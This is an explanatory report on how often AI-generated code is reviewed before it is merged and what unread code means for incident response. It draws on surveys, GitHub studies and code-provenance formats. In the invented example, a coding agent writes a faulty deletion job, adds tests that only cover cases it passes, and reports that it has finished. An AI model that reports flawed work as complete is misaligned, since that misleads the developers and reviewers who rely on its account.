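# Whether AI-generated code is checked before it is accepted, and what that does to incident response

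## What checking generated code means, and what incident responders need to know

Generated code is code that an AI system has written wholly or mostly, whoever submits it. It may be a few lines that a developer takes from an AI assistant, or it may come from a coding agent, an AI system that edits files, runs commands and submits changes over many steps after a person types a request. An agent can produce a whole pull request, which is a proposed change submitted for review before anyone merges it (accepts it into the shared codebase).

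Software developers have checked one another's changes for decades. Verification means any check that gives evidence that a change does what it should and nothing harmful, such as reading, testing, analysis or trial use. Developers have always borrowed libraries and pasted in code they only half understood, but the person who submitted a change had usually written most of it and so had thought about it. A developer using a coding agent can submit a change without having done either. This matters most in an incident, meaning an outage, data loss or security breach that needs an urgent response. Responders have to work out what the failing system does and what else it could damage, possibly from code that nobody in the organisation has read.

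### The path of a change

In an invented example, a company sells concert tickets online, and its database is filling up with abandoned shopping baskets. A developer asks a coding agent to write a job that deletes them every night. The agent looks through the codebase, writes forty lines that delete every basket nobody has touched for thirty days, adds some tests, and reports that it has finished. The code is wrong because baskets stay in the same table after customers pay, so the job would also delete old paid baskets and the tickets attached to them.

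Somebody could stop the job at several points before it reaches production (the machines that serve customers). At each point, they could also wave the change through, which means accepting it without a check that could have led to rejection.

While it works, the agent asks permission to run commands, and the developer clicks "allow" each time. These clicks are action approvals, which permit the agent to do something but don't accept its code. She can grant twenty of them without seeing any of the job's code. When the agent is done, her screen shows the new lines beside the old ones. She can read them, or she can read only the agent's summary and accept all the changes.

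She then opens a pull request, perhaps with a description that the agent also wrote. This doesn't check the code, but it puts the change in front of other people, which a team gives up if it lets developers write straight to the shared codebase. Automated tests run next. They can reject a change, but whether they could have rejected this one depends on which cases they cover. The agent's tests fill an empty database with unpaid baskets, the job deletes them correctly, and all the tests pass.

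A reviewer can approve a change without opening the files, perhaps from the notification. Independent review is review by a person who neither wrote the change nor instructed the agent that wrote it. On a small team, the only reviewer may be the developer who instructed the agent. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) analysed public activity on the code-hosting site GitHub. It found a higher rate of independent review for agents' pull requests than for human ones when it counted the developer who had invoked the agent as a reviewer, and a lower rate when it counted her as an author checking her own work.

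Merging may need no further human decision, since many teams let software merge a change once it has passed the tests and received the required approvals. Deployment then puts the merged code into production. Some teams first release it to a few machines and watch what happens. This is trial use, and it is the last check available. Other teams release it to every machine within minutes. If the code is for a job that runs at night, even a gradual release can't reveal how it behaves until the job first runs.

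Afterwards the company has a record of a passing test run, an approval and a merge, the same record it would have if three people had studied the forty lines. Because the pull request carries the developer's name, the company may have no record of the code's provenance, meaning which tool produced it and at whose instruction. To test directly whether a check could have led to rejection, the company can plant a fault, called a seeded defect, and see whether the check finds it.

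### What a check can yield

Checking code can provide evidence that it works, give someone an understanding of it, and make someone responsible for it. One approval may not do all three, as the ticket company's case shows.

Suppose the team corrects the job, runs it for a week against a copy of the real database, and compares every deletion with a list compiled by hand. This is good evidence that the job works, probably better than most readings of the code would provide. But nobody has read the code, and the developer who asked for it has since left, so incident responders have nobody to call when the job fails.

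Or suppose an engineer from the payments team comes across the original version and reads it out of curiosity. She can explain every line, including why it will delete paid tickets. She understands the job, but she has no evidence that it works, and she isn't responsible for fixing it.

The company's register lists the head of engineering as the owner of every scheduled job. If one goes wrong, he gets the call, can order it switched off, and has to explain the damage to the board. He has never opened this particular job or seen a test result for it.

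Some research supports one of these distinctions, between code that works and code that developers understand. *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (Tavantzis, Trinkenreich and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 sources, mostly articles by practising engineers, and found descriptions of developers who could not explain how a function worked even though it passed all its tests. These are engineers' accounts, not measurements. The review also summarises a controlled study by Alakmeh and colleagues, in which participants steered by AI completed their tasks but were significantly less able to explain what they had done or transfer the knowledge.

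Comprehension debt is working code in use that nobody on the team can explain or safely change. Tavantzis and colleagues instead call a team's lack of understanding cognitive debt and reserve "comprehension debt" for an individual's. They also note that one developer's ignorance of a piece of code does no harm while a colleague can fill the gap. The trouble starts when no colleague can, and it may stay hidden because the tests still pass and the features still ship.

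### How review produces understanding

In *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review* (2013), Bacchelli and Bird compared what Microsoft's developers wanted from code review with what they got. They observed and interviewed 17 developers, surveyed 873 programmers and 165 managers, and sorted 570 review comments by subject. Finding defects was the top motive for 44% of the programmers, but only 14% of the comments concerned defects. Most of those pointed out small logic errors, and only five of the 570 comments were about security. The largest group, at 29%, suggested tidier code. The next largest consisted of questions and answers through which reviewers tried to understand what the change was for.

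Bacchelli and Bird thought that last group helped explain why reviews found so few defects. Programmers told them that finding defects required more understanding than any other aim of review. Reviewers who already knew the files gave deeper comments and found subtler faults, while those new to the files could correct little beyond formatting. At the ticket company, a reviewer would have needed to know what happens to a basket after payment to reject the nightly job for the right reason.

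A reviewer therefore has to understand the code to find serious faults, and some of that understanding stays with the team after the merge. All but one of the developers interviewed gave learning as a reason for reviewing. One manager valued review for "grooming 'backup developers'" in areas that only one or two experts knew, which is about as close as the study comes to discussing incident response.

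There are limits to what one can build on this. The study recorded comments and opinions, and nobody tested whether reviewers could explain the code a month later. The code was also human-written, and that mattered to how reviewers learned: they often went to ask the author in person, between 20% and 40% of the time. A reviewer of agent-written code can ask the developer who typed the request, but she may not have read it either. An engineer in Tavantzis and colleagues' collection observes that when a senior colleague leaves, some of what they understood survives in notes, commit messages and chat history, whereas what an AI coding session held in its context is gone when the session ends. (A team that keeps the transcripts is better placed.)

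The computer scientist Peter Naur argued in *Programming as Theory Building* (1985) that the main product of programming is a theory in the programmers' heads, and that the program text and its documentation are secondary. He took "theory" from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, for whom a person with a theory can do something and also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it. A programmer who has the theory of a program knows what each part of the text corresponds to in the world, why it is written that way, and how best to fit in a new demand. The ticket company's job fails on the correspondence with the world, because the agent wrote "untouched for thirty days" where the developer meant "abandoned".

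In one of Naur's cases, a producer of industrial monitoring systems delivered programs of around 200,000 lines, adapted to each customer's site. The producer's fault-finders had worked on the system full time for years, since the design stage. They relied almost entirely on what they knew and on the annotated program text, and could not think of any other documentation that would help. The programmers who operated particular installations had the documentation and full guidance from the producer's staff, but they still regularly got stuck on problems that the fault-finders solved easily.

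Naur called a program dead once the team that held its theory had dissolved. A dead program can still produce useful results, and people discover that it is dead only when somebody asks for a change and nobody can respond intelligently. On this view, generated code that no one has read would be dead from its first day in production, unless the developer who asked for it had worked out the design herself.

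Naur's evidence is thin, a couple of cases from his own experience or from people with first-hand contact, and he drew the extreme conclusion that re-establishing a program's theory from the documentation alone is "strictly impossible". His argument also implies a limit on what reviewers can learn from reading code. He thought that reading the text was not enough even for a new member of the team, who has to work alongside people who already have the theory. If he was right, somebody who spends ten minutes reading forty lines of an agent's code picks up some of the theory, but much less than an author would have had.

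### The stages of an incident

Two US government guides set out how to respond to an incident. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote its *Cybersecurity Incident & Vulnerability Response Playbooks* (2021) for federal agencies. The playbooks run from preparation through detection and analysis, containment, and eradication and recovery to post-incident work. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), written for the National Institute of Standards and Technology, organises the same activities differently. Both guides cover only security incidents, and CISA's excludes events that seem to result from unintentional behaviour alone. A nightly job that deletes customers' tickets by mistake is therefore outside their scope, although the people dealing with it face much the same questions.

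| Stage | Question | At the ticket company |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Is something wrong, and is it an incident? | Customers report that tickets have vanished from their accounts |
| Scoping | What has the system affected, and what else could it have affected? | Only tickets, or payments and refunds as well? |
| Containment | What must we stop or disconnect, and what will that break? | Somebody with authority has to switch off the job |
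| Diagnosis | What happened, in what order, and why? | Somebody has to connect "untouched" with paid baskets |
| Repair | What removes the cause, and is the restored system sound? | Correct the job, restore the tickets from a clean backup |
| Reporting | Whom must we tell, what, and by when? | Customers, perhaps a regulator and the concert venues |

The stages overlap, and CISA notes that many of the activities repeat until the incident closes. The stages together make up most of the time to recovery, which runs from the start of the incident until service is restored. Reporting can continue well after that.

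In SecurityWeek's summary of the CISA playbook, responders determine the scope of the investigation during detection and analysis, before containment. Nelson and colleagues advise responders to estimate an incident's impact and scope, keep refining the estimate, and use scope as one factor in deciding how fast to act. They say that determining an incident's magnitude is often among the hardest parts of the work. Responders should look for signs of trouble on the assets they know are affected and on other potential targets. If they skip this or do it superficially, the incident may continue indefinitely somewhere nobody is watching.

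To list the other potential targets, responders need to know the system's reach, meaning everything it can read, change, call or trigger, whether or not it has done so. Suppose the agent gave the nightly job a database account that the company already used for other purposes, and that this account can also alter payment records. The job is known only to have removed tickets, but the payment records are also within its reach. Until somebody checks those records, the company cannot tell its customers or its bank that they are intact. A responder who knows only about the tickets will switch off the job, restore the tickets and close the incident without finding out whether the payment records were altered.

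That suggests that if nobody has read the code, nobody may be able to work out quickly what it can affect during an incident. This hypothesis assumes that reading a change teaches the reader what the code can affect, that the knowledge lasts until the incident, and that responders have no faster way to get it. Naur's fault-finders lend it some support. So does one engineer's claim, in Tavantzis and colleagues' review, that a ten-minute fix becomes a four-hour investigation when no one understands the system, though those times are an illustration, not measurements.

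There are also decent reasons to doubt the hypothesis. The job's database permissions are set outside the forty lines of code, so a reviewer could read every line and still not know about the payment records, while an administrator who had read none of the code could look up the permissions in a minute. Engineers also already use AI systems to explain unfamiliar code during incidents, though one engineer warns that the explanations are only a starting point. And teams lose their knowledge of human-written code too, when people leave or forget, so unread generated code should be compared with the half-remembered code that teams were already running. If responders can list what each can reach equally fast, the hypothesis is wrong.

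## How often generated code is checked

Nearly all developers who use AI tools report making some effort to check what the tools produce. In public repositories, researchers have found no trace of human involvement in 84% of the pull requests that agents opened. Both findings can be true, because a developer may read an agent's code on her own screen without leaving a record, and many of the pull requests with no such trace may never have become part of any product. Estimating the chance that somebody read a given piece of code from such figures requires knowing whom the researchers asked, what they counted as a check and which changes they included.

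### What developers say

Sonar, which sells the code-checking tool SonarQube, surveyed 1,149 people online in October 2025 for its *State of Code Developer Survey report* (2026). All of them used AI at work, and most were software engineers. The report says that 96% of developers don't fully trust AI-generated code to be functionally correct, but only 48% always check it before committing it (saving it to the project's recorded history).

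Both figures depend on which answers Sonar counted on a scale of agreement. The 96% are everyone who did not "completely agree" that they trusted the code, so they may include people who trust it fairly well. The 48% are those who completely agreed that "I always check my AI-generated or assisted code before committing it". Another 27% agreed somewhat, and 14% disagreed. It is unclear what agreeing somewhat with "always" means, but these people presumably check more often than not. In the same survey, 95% said they spent at least some effort on reviewing, testing and correcting AI output, and 59% called that effort moderate or substantial.

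So the 52% who did not completely agree are mostly people who check some of the time. The statement also did not define a check, so a developer who only glances at the code could agree as readily as one who reads every line. Code that nobody checked before the commit may still be reviewed in a pull request. Sonar sells a code-checking tool, SonarQube, and benefits if people think developers check too little. In a summary of the survey, Sonar says SonarQube users are 44% less likely to have outages caused by AI-generated code. That figure compares what users and non-users reported about themselves, and firms that buy a checking tool may also be more careful in other ways.

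Smaller surveys by university researchers have asked more detailed questions. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke et al., 2026) surveyed 203 users of coding agents in August and September 2026. About half (52%) said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents generated, yet 69% agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with it. When asked how they reviewed the code, 63% said they compared the output with the requirements and 56% inspected the changed lines. Only 38% relied on automated tests, 21% on another developer and 12% on another AI tool. The figure for other developers is low partly because a third of the respondents were freelancers or independent developers, who may have no colleague to ask.

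Wu and colleagues also asked developers about approving seven kinds of action, including reading secret files, changing production settings and running destructive commands. Of the 105 developers who reviewed code carefully, 61% often approved at least one kind without close review. Among the rest, 67% did, but with so few respondents the difference could easily be chance. How carefully a developer reviews code is therefore a poor guide to how carefully she reviews actions. At the ticket company, the developer could have studied all forty lines of the nightly job after letting the agent run an unchecked command against the live database.

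This sample is not representative, and Wu and colleagues did not try to make it so. They recruited mostly through LinkedIn and a paid survey platform, and discarded 251 of 583 submissions because the respondents finished implausibly fast. The 203 who remain are probably more conscientious than most people, at least when answering surveys.

Reviewers also say they hold generated code to a higher standard. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) asked 239 practitioners in 31 countries matched questions about human-authored and AI-authored pull requests. Of these, 61.1% required more evidence before approving an AI-authored change. If doubts remained at the end of a review, 43.9% would block an AI-authored change, compared with 19.4% for a human-authored one. Respondents were also less willing to accept test coverage as sufficient evidence for AI-authored changes, and 55.2%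 would rely on their own reasoning through the critical cases, compared with 28.5% for human-authored changes.

People don't always apply the standards they describe. Rahman and colleagues cite an experiment in which Singh and colleagues asked 385 developers whether to accept small code revisions labelled as written by a human or an AI. The label had no statistically supported effect on what they accepted, but they accepted more of the incorrect revisions when the code was more complex. The experiment used single revisions with assigned labels, so it doesn't rule out that reviewers are stricter in their own projects, where they have to deal with the consequences.

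### What managers say

Surveys of managers describe a company's rules better than what happens on a busy afternoon. Several vendors have run them, and the results conflict.

In Harness' *State of AI-Driven Software Releases* (2026), a survey of 500 engineering leaders by a firm that sells software-delivery tools, 57% said that a person still reviews every line of AI-generated code. New Relic, which sells monitoring software, found that most teams often ship such code without checking it line by line, according to Help Net Security's *Senior engineers are spending their week cleaning up AI-generated code* (2026). These findings can't both describe the typical team unless the two firms surveyed very different companies. New Relic has some reason to stress what review misses, but the Harness figure is also hard to reconcile with Wu and colleagues' survey, in which most developers thought line-by-line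 review could not keep up. ITPro's *AI-generated code is in vogue* reports that 67% of developers surveyed by Cloudsmith, which sells a service for storing and distributing software packages, said they review code before deployment, a weaker claim than reviewing every line.

CloudBees, which also sells software-delivery tools, is more useful here because its survey touched on exceptions to the rules. *81% of Enterprise Technology Leaders Report Production Failures from AI-Generated Code* (CloudBees, 2026) draws on a survey of 213 enterprise technology leaders by the research agency TrendCandy. Only half of them believed that their company always applied its formal review process to AI code, according to a report by the German outlet heise, relayed by SoylentNews. CloudBees gives a margin of error of eight percentage points, which would put the true share between 42% and 58% if the sample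 was random.

In CloudBees' *The Code Abundance Challenge* (2026), 92% of the leaders surveyed said they were confident that AI-generated code was ready for production before it shipped. If half of them could not say that their review process always ran, at least two in five were confident in the code but could not say it was always reviewed. Their confidence must have rested on something else, perhaps automated tests. SoylentNews gives some support for this, reporting that 62% had increased automated testing in response to AI code, while 30% had added manual checks.

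Reviewers may also change how they read code while the formal process stays the same. In *The agentic pivot*, a study by the collaboration software company Atlassian, 78% of leaders said their teams still used the same traditional peer review for AI-generated code. Yet only 7% of the developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues said they reviewed pull requests full of such code in roughly the same way as others, and 57% said they paid more attention to whether the change was needlessly large or complex.

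### What public repositories show

Pull request records don't depend on people accurately reporting their own habits, but they cover only activity on the platform. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) examined 33,596 pull requests that AI agents had opened in GitHub repositories with at least 100 stars (users' bookmarks, a rough sign of popularity). Of these, 61.4% had no recorded review and another 22.7% had recorded reviews only from AI systems, so 84% had no recorded human participation.

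The 84% figure from Duma and colleagues does not show that 84% of accepted generated code goes unchecked. They describe no step that removes unmerged pull requests, so their total appears to include changes that maintainers rejected, ignored or had not yet reached. If a maintainer keeps bad code out by closing a pull request without commenting, that pull request still counts as unreviewed. So does one approved without a comment, because Duma and colleagues could not tell from the records whether anyone had inspected the code.

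In the more informative part of the study, Duma and colleagues compare agents with people in the repositories for which their dataset has pull requests by both. The table gives their counts as shares of all pull requests in each group.

| | Agents' pull requests, all repositories | Agents' pull requests, shared repositories | People's pull requests, shared repositories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 33,596 | 9,616 | 5,574 |
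| No recorded review | 61.4% | 28.9% | 34.5% |
| AI reviewers only | 22.7% | 41.0% | 34.7% |
| People and AI reviewers | 12.0% | 24.4% | 14.3% |
| People only | 3.9% | 5.7% | 16.5% |
| Any human participation | 15.9% | 30.1% | 30.8% |

In the shared repositories, people took part in reviewing 30.1% of agent pull requests and 30.8% of human ones. The 84% therefore depends heavily on where the agents were working. In the other repositories, people took part in reviewing only about 10% of the 23,980 agent pull requests. Some of these repositories may belong to a single developer who uses an agent and has nobody else to review the code. Others may have many human contributors who are missing from the dataset, since it contains only a sample of human pull requests.

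People participated equally in reviewing agent and human pull requests, but they did not scrutinize them equally. Reviews by people alone were nearly three times as common for human pull requests as for agent ones. Instructions to an AI tool, such as to fix a failing check, made up 26% of people's comments on agent pull requests and under 2% on human ones. Someone who gives such an instruction may have read the code closely or may only have seen that a test failed. Excluding these instructions and commands to other automated systems, people wrote about 43 comments per hundred agent pull requests and 74 per hundred human ones. These counts still include remarks like "thanks" and "lgtm" (looks good to me), which Duma and colleagues could not reliably separate from technical criticism. They also did not adjust for the size or difficulty of the changes, so smaller changes by agents could account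 for some of the gap.

Agarwal and colleagues counted only merged pull requests, which excluded code that was never accepted. They collected the full histories of 2,860 public repositories, each with at least ten stars and with pull requests by both agents and people. In mid-2025, more than half of the merged agent pull requests had received no human review. By February 2026 that share had fallen to about 12%, slightly below the rate for pull requests by people, which stayed near 14% throughout.

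This is the most encouraging result in the repository research. It suggests that projects which first merged agents' work without review came to treat it more like anyone else's. But it only covers whether a review took place, and the reviews may still have become shallower. Agarwal and colleagues cite a study by Yu and colleagues in which individual reviewers approved more and commented less over time. In Agarwal and colleagues' own data, half of the agents' merged pull requests had no review comments, compared with 38% of the human ones.

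The unreviewed merges were also unevenly spread across projects and kinds of change. In every month, the median project reviewed nearly all its merged pull requests, whether agents or people had written them. But 34% of the repositories with agent pull requests in May 2025 merged all of them without review, as did 13% in February 2026. Projects that skipped some reviews merged 69% of agents' changes to tests without human review, 41% of refactorings (changes to the structure of code that should not change its behaviour) and 25% of bug fixes.

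Agarwal and colleagues think this shows that projects choose what to review by how risky it seems. If so, accepting tests without review is questionable. At the ticket company, a reviewer who skipped the agent's tests would have had no reason to doubt the passing result. A team that doesn't read an agent's tests but relies on them to check the rest of its code has less protection than someone reading the team's records would think.

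The data behind the 12% figure also yield 34.5%, which is the share of merged agent pull requests without human review when Agarwal and colleagues weight every project equally, regardless of size, and average over the whole period. The corresponding figure for human pull requests is 30.5%. The 12% figure is the better guide to recent practice across all the pull requests in the sample, while the 34.5% figure describes the average project over a period in which habits were changing fast.

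Neither is close to Duma and colleagues' figures. They found no human participation in 69% of the human pull requests in their shared repositories, more than twice Agarwal and colleagues' 30.5%. The gap is about as wide for agents' pull requests, so it must come largely from differences in which pull requests the two teams included, whether they counted a silent approval as a review, and how they averaged.

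### Whether the person who asked for the code counts as a reviewer

Agarwal and colleagues also recorded who took part in each review. In their data, the rate of independent review depends on how one counts the developer who invoked the agent.

| Who took part, average project | Agents' merged pull requests | People's merged pull requests |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 34.5% | 30.5% |
| Only the author, or the developer who invoked the agent | 40.1% | 21.5% |
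| One other person | 4.6% | 18.7% |
| Several people | 20.8% | 29.3% |

If the agent counts as the author of its code, a review by the developer who invoked it is independent. The last three rows for agents then add up to 65.5% with independent review. For human pull requests, only the last two rows qualify, because an author can't independently review her own work, and they add up to 48.0%. By this measure, agents' code gets independent review more often than people's.

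If the agent instead counts as a tool, the developer who used it is the author, and her review is a check of her own work. The 40.1% then no longer counts as independent review, which leaves 25.4% for agents against the same 48.0% for people. The pull requests are the same, but by this definition agents' code gets about half as much independent review as people's code.

The first view has some merit, because the developer didn't write the code and may notice things that an author would pass over. She also knows better than anyone what she wanted. At the ticket company, she could have caught the agent treating "abandoned" as "untouched for thirty days". But she chose the task, wrote the instructions and wants it finished. If she has forgotten that paid baskets stay in the same table, both her request and her review will suffer, whereas a colleague from the payments team might remember. Independent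 review exists largely to catch errors that the person behind a change can't see, and the 25.4% is the right figure for that purpose.

It also fits the survey evidence fairly well. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 21% of respondents said they relied on another developer to review agents' code. That figure describes respondents' habits, while Agarwal and colleagues counted merged pull requests, so the two numbers don't measure the same thing, but both suggest that a second person looks at generated code in a minority of cases.

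When the developer who invoked the agent was the only reviewer, an incident investigator has at most one person to ask about the code, and taking part in the review doesn't prove that the developer understood it. Agarwal and colleagues could see who wrote in a discussion, but not how closely anyone had read the change.

### What to expect of a company's team

Most incident responders work for organisations whose code is private, and public repositories are a weak guide to how those organisations review code. Many public projects have only one maintainer and nobody else to review changes. Companies can require a second person's approval before every merge, and their reviewers can discuss code in person or in private chats that researchers can't see. Review should therefore be more common in companies than the public figures suggest. But compulsory approval also gives busy reviewers a reason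 to approve code without reading it, so a company's records may overstate how well its code is reviewed.

Self-merge rates for public projects in general can also mislead, because on many teams the author merges a change after a colleague has approved it. *Analysis of 802,979 GitHub pull requests reveals self-merge rates hit 71%* (2026), a press release from CodePulse, treats the 71% of pull requests that developers merged themselves in 2025 as code that shipped without another developer's approval.

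Comparisons between agents and people can also count generated code as human. Agarwal and colleagues identified agents' pull requests by account names, branch names and traces in the first commit, and counted all others as human unless GitHub marked them as a bot's. Their "human rate" of 14% is therefore the rate for pull requests without a visible agent. It includes pull requests that a developer submitted under her own name after an assistant wrote the code in her editor. Sonar's respondents estimated that AI had generated or significantly assisted 42% of the code they committed, so the human group probably contains a good deal of generated code.

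The few companies that describe their own practice mostly report strain on reviewers. At an event hosted by CloudBees, Gerard McMahon of Fidelity Investments said that as the firm's engineers got better at using AI tools, its senior engineers took on a disproportionate share of the reviewing, changes went back and forth more often, and the productivity gains turned negative. Salesforce's *Scaling code reviews* reports that code arrived faster, pull requests took longer to get through, and senior reviewers switched daily between several large AI-assisted changes, which left them less able to analyse each one. Salesforce describes these problems to introduce a review system it built in response. Neither company says it stopped reviewing code, but both describe conditions that would tempt reviewers to skim.

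Intercom, a maker of customer-service software, openly shifted some code review from people to an agent. According to an account from the same CloudBees event, the agent automatically approved 19.2% of pull requests, under written guidelines and a size limit. The agent can refuse a change, so it provides a check. But no person has to read the changes it approves, so if one causes an incident, the team may begin its response knowing nothing about that change.

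Some developers have deliberately stopped reading the code they generate. *Vibe Coding* (Michels, Abu Ghazaleh and colleagues, 2026) defines vibe coding as describing what one wants in plain language and judging the result by running it. Running a program tests only the cases that somebody thinks to try. The paper cites a developer, Peter Steinberger, who has described running about a hundred agents at once on one codebase without stopping to read what they wrote.

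At a company that uses AI tools, the developer who asked for a piece of generated code probably ran it and looked over at least part of it. Some automated tests probably passed, and a colleague probably approved the code if the company's settings required approval. But nobody may have read every line, and the colleague may have approved the code without reading it. Written rules are not a reliable guide to what was checked. In a survey of 831 engineers for Black Duck, which sells security-testing tools, only 30% reported a fully governed approach to AI coding and a quarter had no defined policy, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Coding Adoption Hits 97% but Governance Lags Behind*. Where there is a policy, the CloudBees survey suggests that about half of company leaders believe it is always followed.

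These expectations are averages, and teams differ too much for an average to show what a particular team does. If companies resemble the public projects that Agarwal and colleagues studied, most teams review nearly everything that agents submit, and a minority review none of it. A responder dealing with unfamiliar code has to find out which kind of team it came from.

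## Recording which code was generated and who answers for it

A team can't measure how it treats generated code until it can identify that code. Researchers studying public repositories had to use account names and other traces to infer which code was generated, and they counted the rest as human-written. A company can avoid this guesswork by having its tools record where code came from as they produce it, instead of trying to work it out after an incident.

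### Guessing afterwards

In *A Study on Developer Behaviors for Validating and Repairing LLM-Generated Code*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2024) gave 28 people, most of them students, three small Java projects to repair. GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, had written the faulty parts, but the researchers told only half the participants this. They later asked the other 14 whether they had realised that an AI had written the code, and 11 said no, although they had Copilot running in their editor.

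Nobody asked the 14 participants to sort generated code from human code, so this was not quite a test of recognition, and people who are looking for generated code may be better at spotting it. But an engineer who opens an unfamiliar file during an incident usually isn't looking for it either. The signs that participants mentioned are also weak. Careful programmers write full comments and descriptive variable names too, and the odd mistakes, such as copying the expected answer into the program, came from a version of Copilot that is now years out of date.

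Even developers who used the tool themselves may not know which lines they wrote. *Choose Your Own Adventure* (2026), a study of AI-assisted programming, reports that developers described trouble telling generated code from their own. One was annoyed when an assistant mixed new code into uncommitted work, because the two were hard to separate later. After a developer and an assistant have both edited a line several times, it may have no single author, and a record that allows only "human" or "AI" will then be wrong.

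### Four kinds of record

The easiest record to make is a label on the pull request. It takes one click, or none if the agent opens the pull request from its own account, and reviewers see it before they start reading. But the label covers the whole pull request, so it would look the same if the ticket company's developer had rewritten thirty of the nightly job's forty lines by hand. It also sits on the code-hosting site, outside the code's own history, so a company that changes hosts may lose it. Code that a developer adds directly to the shared codebase has no pull request to label.

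A trailer, which is a structured line in the commit message, can record that code was generated. It stays in the repository's history, where software can search for it and count it. If the tool doesn't add the trailer, the developer has to type it. But many teams squash a pull request when they merge it, which replaces all its commits with one new commit and one new message. If the person merging trims the trailer from that message, the record is lost. If they keep it, the whole change is marked as generated, even if only one of its ten commits was. And when someone later copies the function into another file, the new commit has no trailer and names that person as the author.

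For finer, line-level records, the editor or agent notes as it works which model and conversation produced each range of lines. Developers normally use the command `git blame` to find out who last changed a line, but as Thoughtworks' *Agent Trace* (2026) points out, it can't distinguish a human's change from an AI's or from a joint one. Line-level records can, provided that every tool the team uses writes them and something keeps them matched to the code. The second condition is harder to meet, because inserting a few lines at the top of a file shifts every range below, reformatting changes many lines at once, and squashing commits can remove the one to which the ranges refer. Code that a developer pastes from a chat window in her browser may never enter the record.

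Stored session transcripts hold the developer's instructions, the agent's replies and the commands it ran, so they are the best place to find out why the code was written the way it was. At the ticket company, a transcript would show the developer asking for "abandoned" baskets to be deleted and the agent choosing thirty days as the cutoff.

*Between the Commits* (Leith, 2026) shows how much a full set of transcripts can add to a commit history. Leith published the history of a 21,000-line Python tool written entirely by Anthropic's Claude models from 678 instructions, over 25 sessions and 210 commits. Software written for the study traces a block of code to the instruction, discovery or correction that produced it. In 14.3% of the events in which Claude generated code, it made a real error that its own tests caught before the commit. The commit history doesn't record those errors, though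 an incident responder might want to know which parts of the code gave the agent trouble.

Transcripts are hard to keep properly. They are long, and they can contain passwords or customer data that the agent read along the way, so the company has to decide who may open them and when to delete them. The link from code to transcript can also be lost. Leith's tracing software missed code when part of a file was moved elsewhere, and it needed an extra mechanical step to trace that code. Transcripts are also an unreliable guide to the code they accompany. Claude's statements were 91.1% accurate when it explained how something already worked and 89.3% accurate when it diagnosed a cause. Those rates come from one project, but a responder should treat an agent's old explanation as a lead to follow up.

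### Agent Trace and other open formats

If each tool keeps line-level records in its own format, a team that uses three tools has three partial histories. *Agent Trace* (2026), a proposal from the AI code editor company Cursor, defines a common format that links code to the model and conversation that produced it. One independent implementation, documented on docs.rs, stores line ranges, the type of contributor, version-control details and a hash (a short fingerprint) of the content. The hash can identify a block that has moved, but it no longer matches once somebody edits the block.

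Agent Trace is still a draft specification, version 0.1.0, dated January 2026 and marked "request for comments". Cognition's *Agent Trace* (2026) lists Cloudflare, Vercel and Google's coding agent Jules among its supporters, though most of the companies listed sell developer tools, and supporting a draft commits them to little. In April 2026 Thoughtworks, a software consultancy, placed Agent Trace in "Assess", a category for technologies worth exploring, and reported early interest from teams. Engineers can already try it. Classmethod's *Tracing the Lineage of AI Code with Agent Trace × Jujutsu* describes a version that writes traces through hooks in Claude Code, which are commands that run automatically at set points in the agent's work.

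The Agent Trace specification lets each team decide how to store its traces. This makes the specification easier to adopt, but storage largely determines whether a record survives a squash or a change of host. Two teams that both use Agent Trace may therefore be able to recover very different information during an incident.

Other formats record related information. A draft schema by Birkholz and Heldt (2026) combines file attribution with a replayable record of the session. TRACE, described in Infosecurity Magazine's *Linux Foundation Introduces TRACE Standard for AI Runtime Evidence*, has a confusingly similar name but a different purpose. It uses hardware to attest to what AI agents did while running, so it would help more with establishing an agent's actions than with identifying who or what wrote a line of code.

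### Whether a label changes the review

A label might do more than help with counting. If reviewers know that code is generated, they might check it harder.

Tang and colleagues found some evidence of this. Participants who knew that Copilot had written the code fixed 57.7% of the bugs, against 44.6% for those who did not. The informed participants also reported more effort and spent longer looking at the material. They seemed to search more for where functions were defined and used, but that difference could easily be chance (p = 0.078). They spent less time on the document that set out what each program should do, 49 seconds against 67. That would be a problem at the ticket company, where the code is tidy and the mistake concerns what "abandoned" means.

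*The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions* (Singh, Sovrano and colleagues, 2026) reports the larger experiment, with 385 participants. The label made no statistically supported difference. Reviewers tended to accept more incorrect revisions when the code was complex, and there was no supported evidence that the label changed this tendency.

Both results can be true, because the two experiments gave people different tasks and made different comparisons. Tang and colleagues' participants knew they were there to repair code and had up to twenty minutes for each project, so extra effort could lead to more repairs. Singh and colleagues' participants made a single decision to accept or reject, and a reviewer can read more warily and still reach the same decision. Tang and colleagues compared people who were told about the AI with people who were told nothing, while Singh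 and colleagues compared an "AI" label with a "human" one. By 2026 many developers may have suspected AI involvement regardless of the label, though neither experiment tested that.

The statistics are also inconclusive. With 14 people in each group, Tang and colleagues' result only just passed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.042), and a null result from 385 people doesn't rule out a small effect. An older study by Huang and colleagues, which Rahman and colleagues summarise, found that 37 students accepted changes labelled as machine-made slightly less often, but the label referred to an automated repair tool that predated today's AI models.

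A team should therefore not expect a label to improve its reviews much. Keeping changes simple has better experimental support. The reason to label generated code is that the team can later find it and see what happened to it.

### The Linux kernel's rules

Open-source projects have had to settle these questions in public. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, cite a count by Hora and Robbes, who found AI policies in 118 of the 1,000 most-starred repositories on GitHub. Of those policies, 78% permitted AI-assisted contributions, 51% required contributors to disclose them and 74% required human involvement. More projects insisted on a person, then, than on a label. (Hackaday's claim, in *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews* (2026), that most open-source projects have banned or heavily curtailed such contributions is hard to square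 with this count.)

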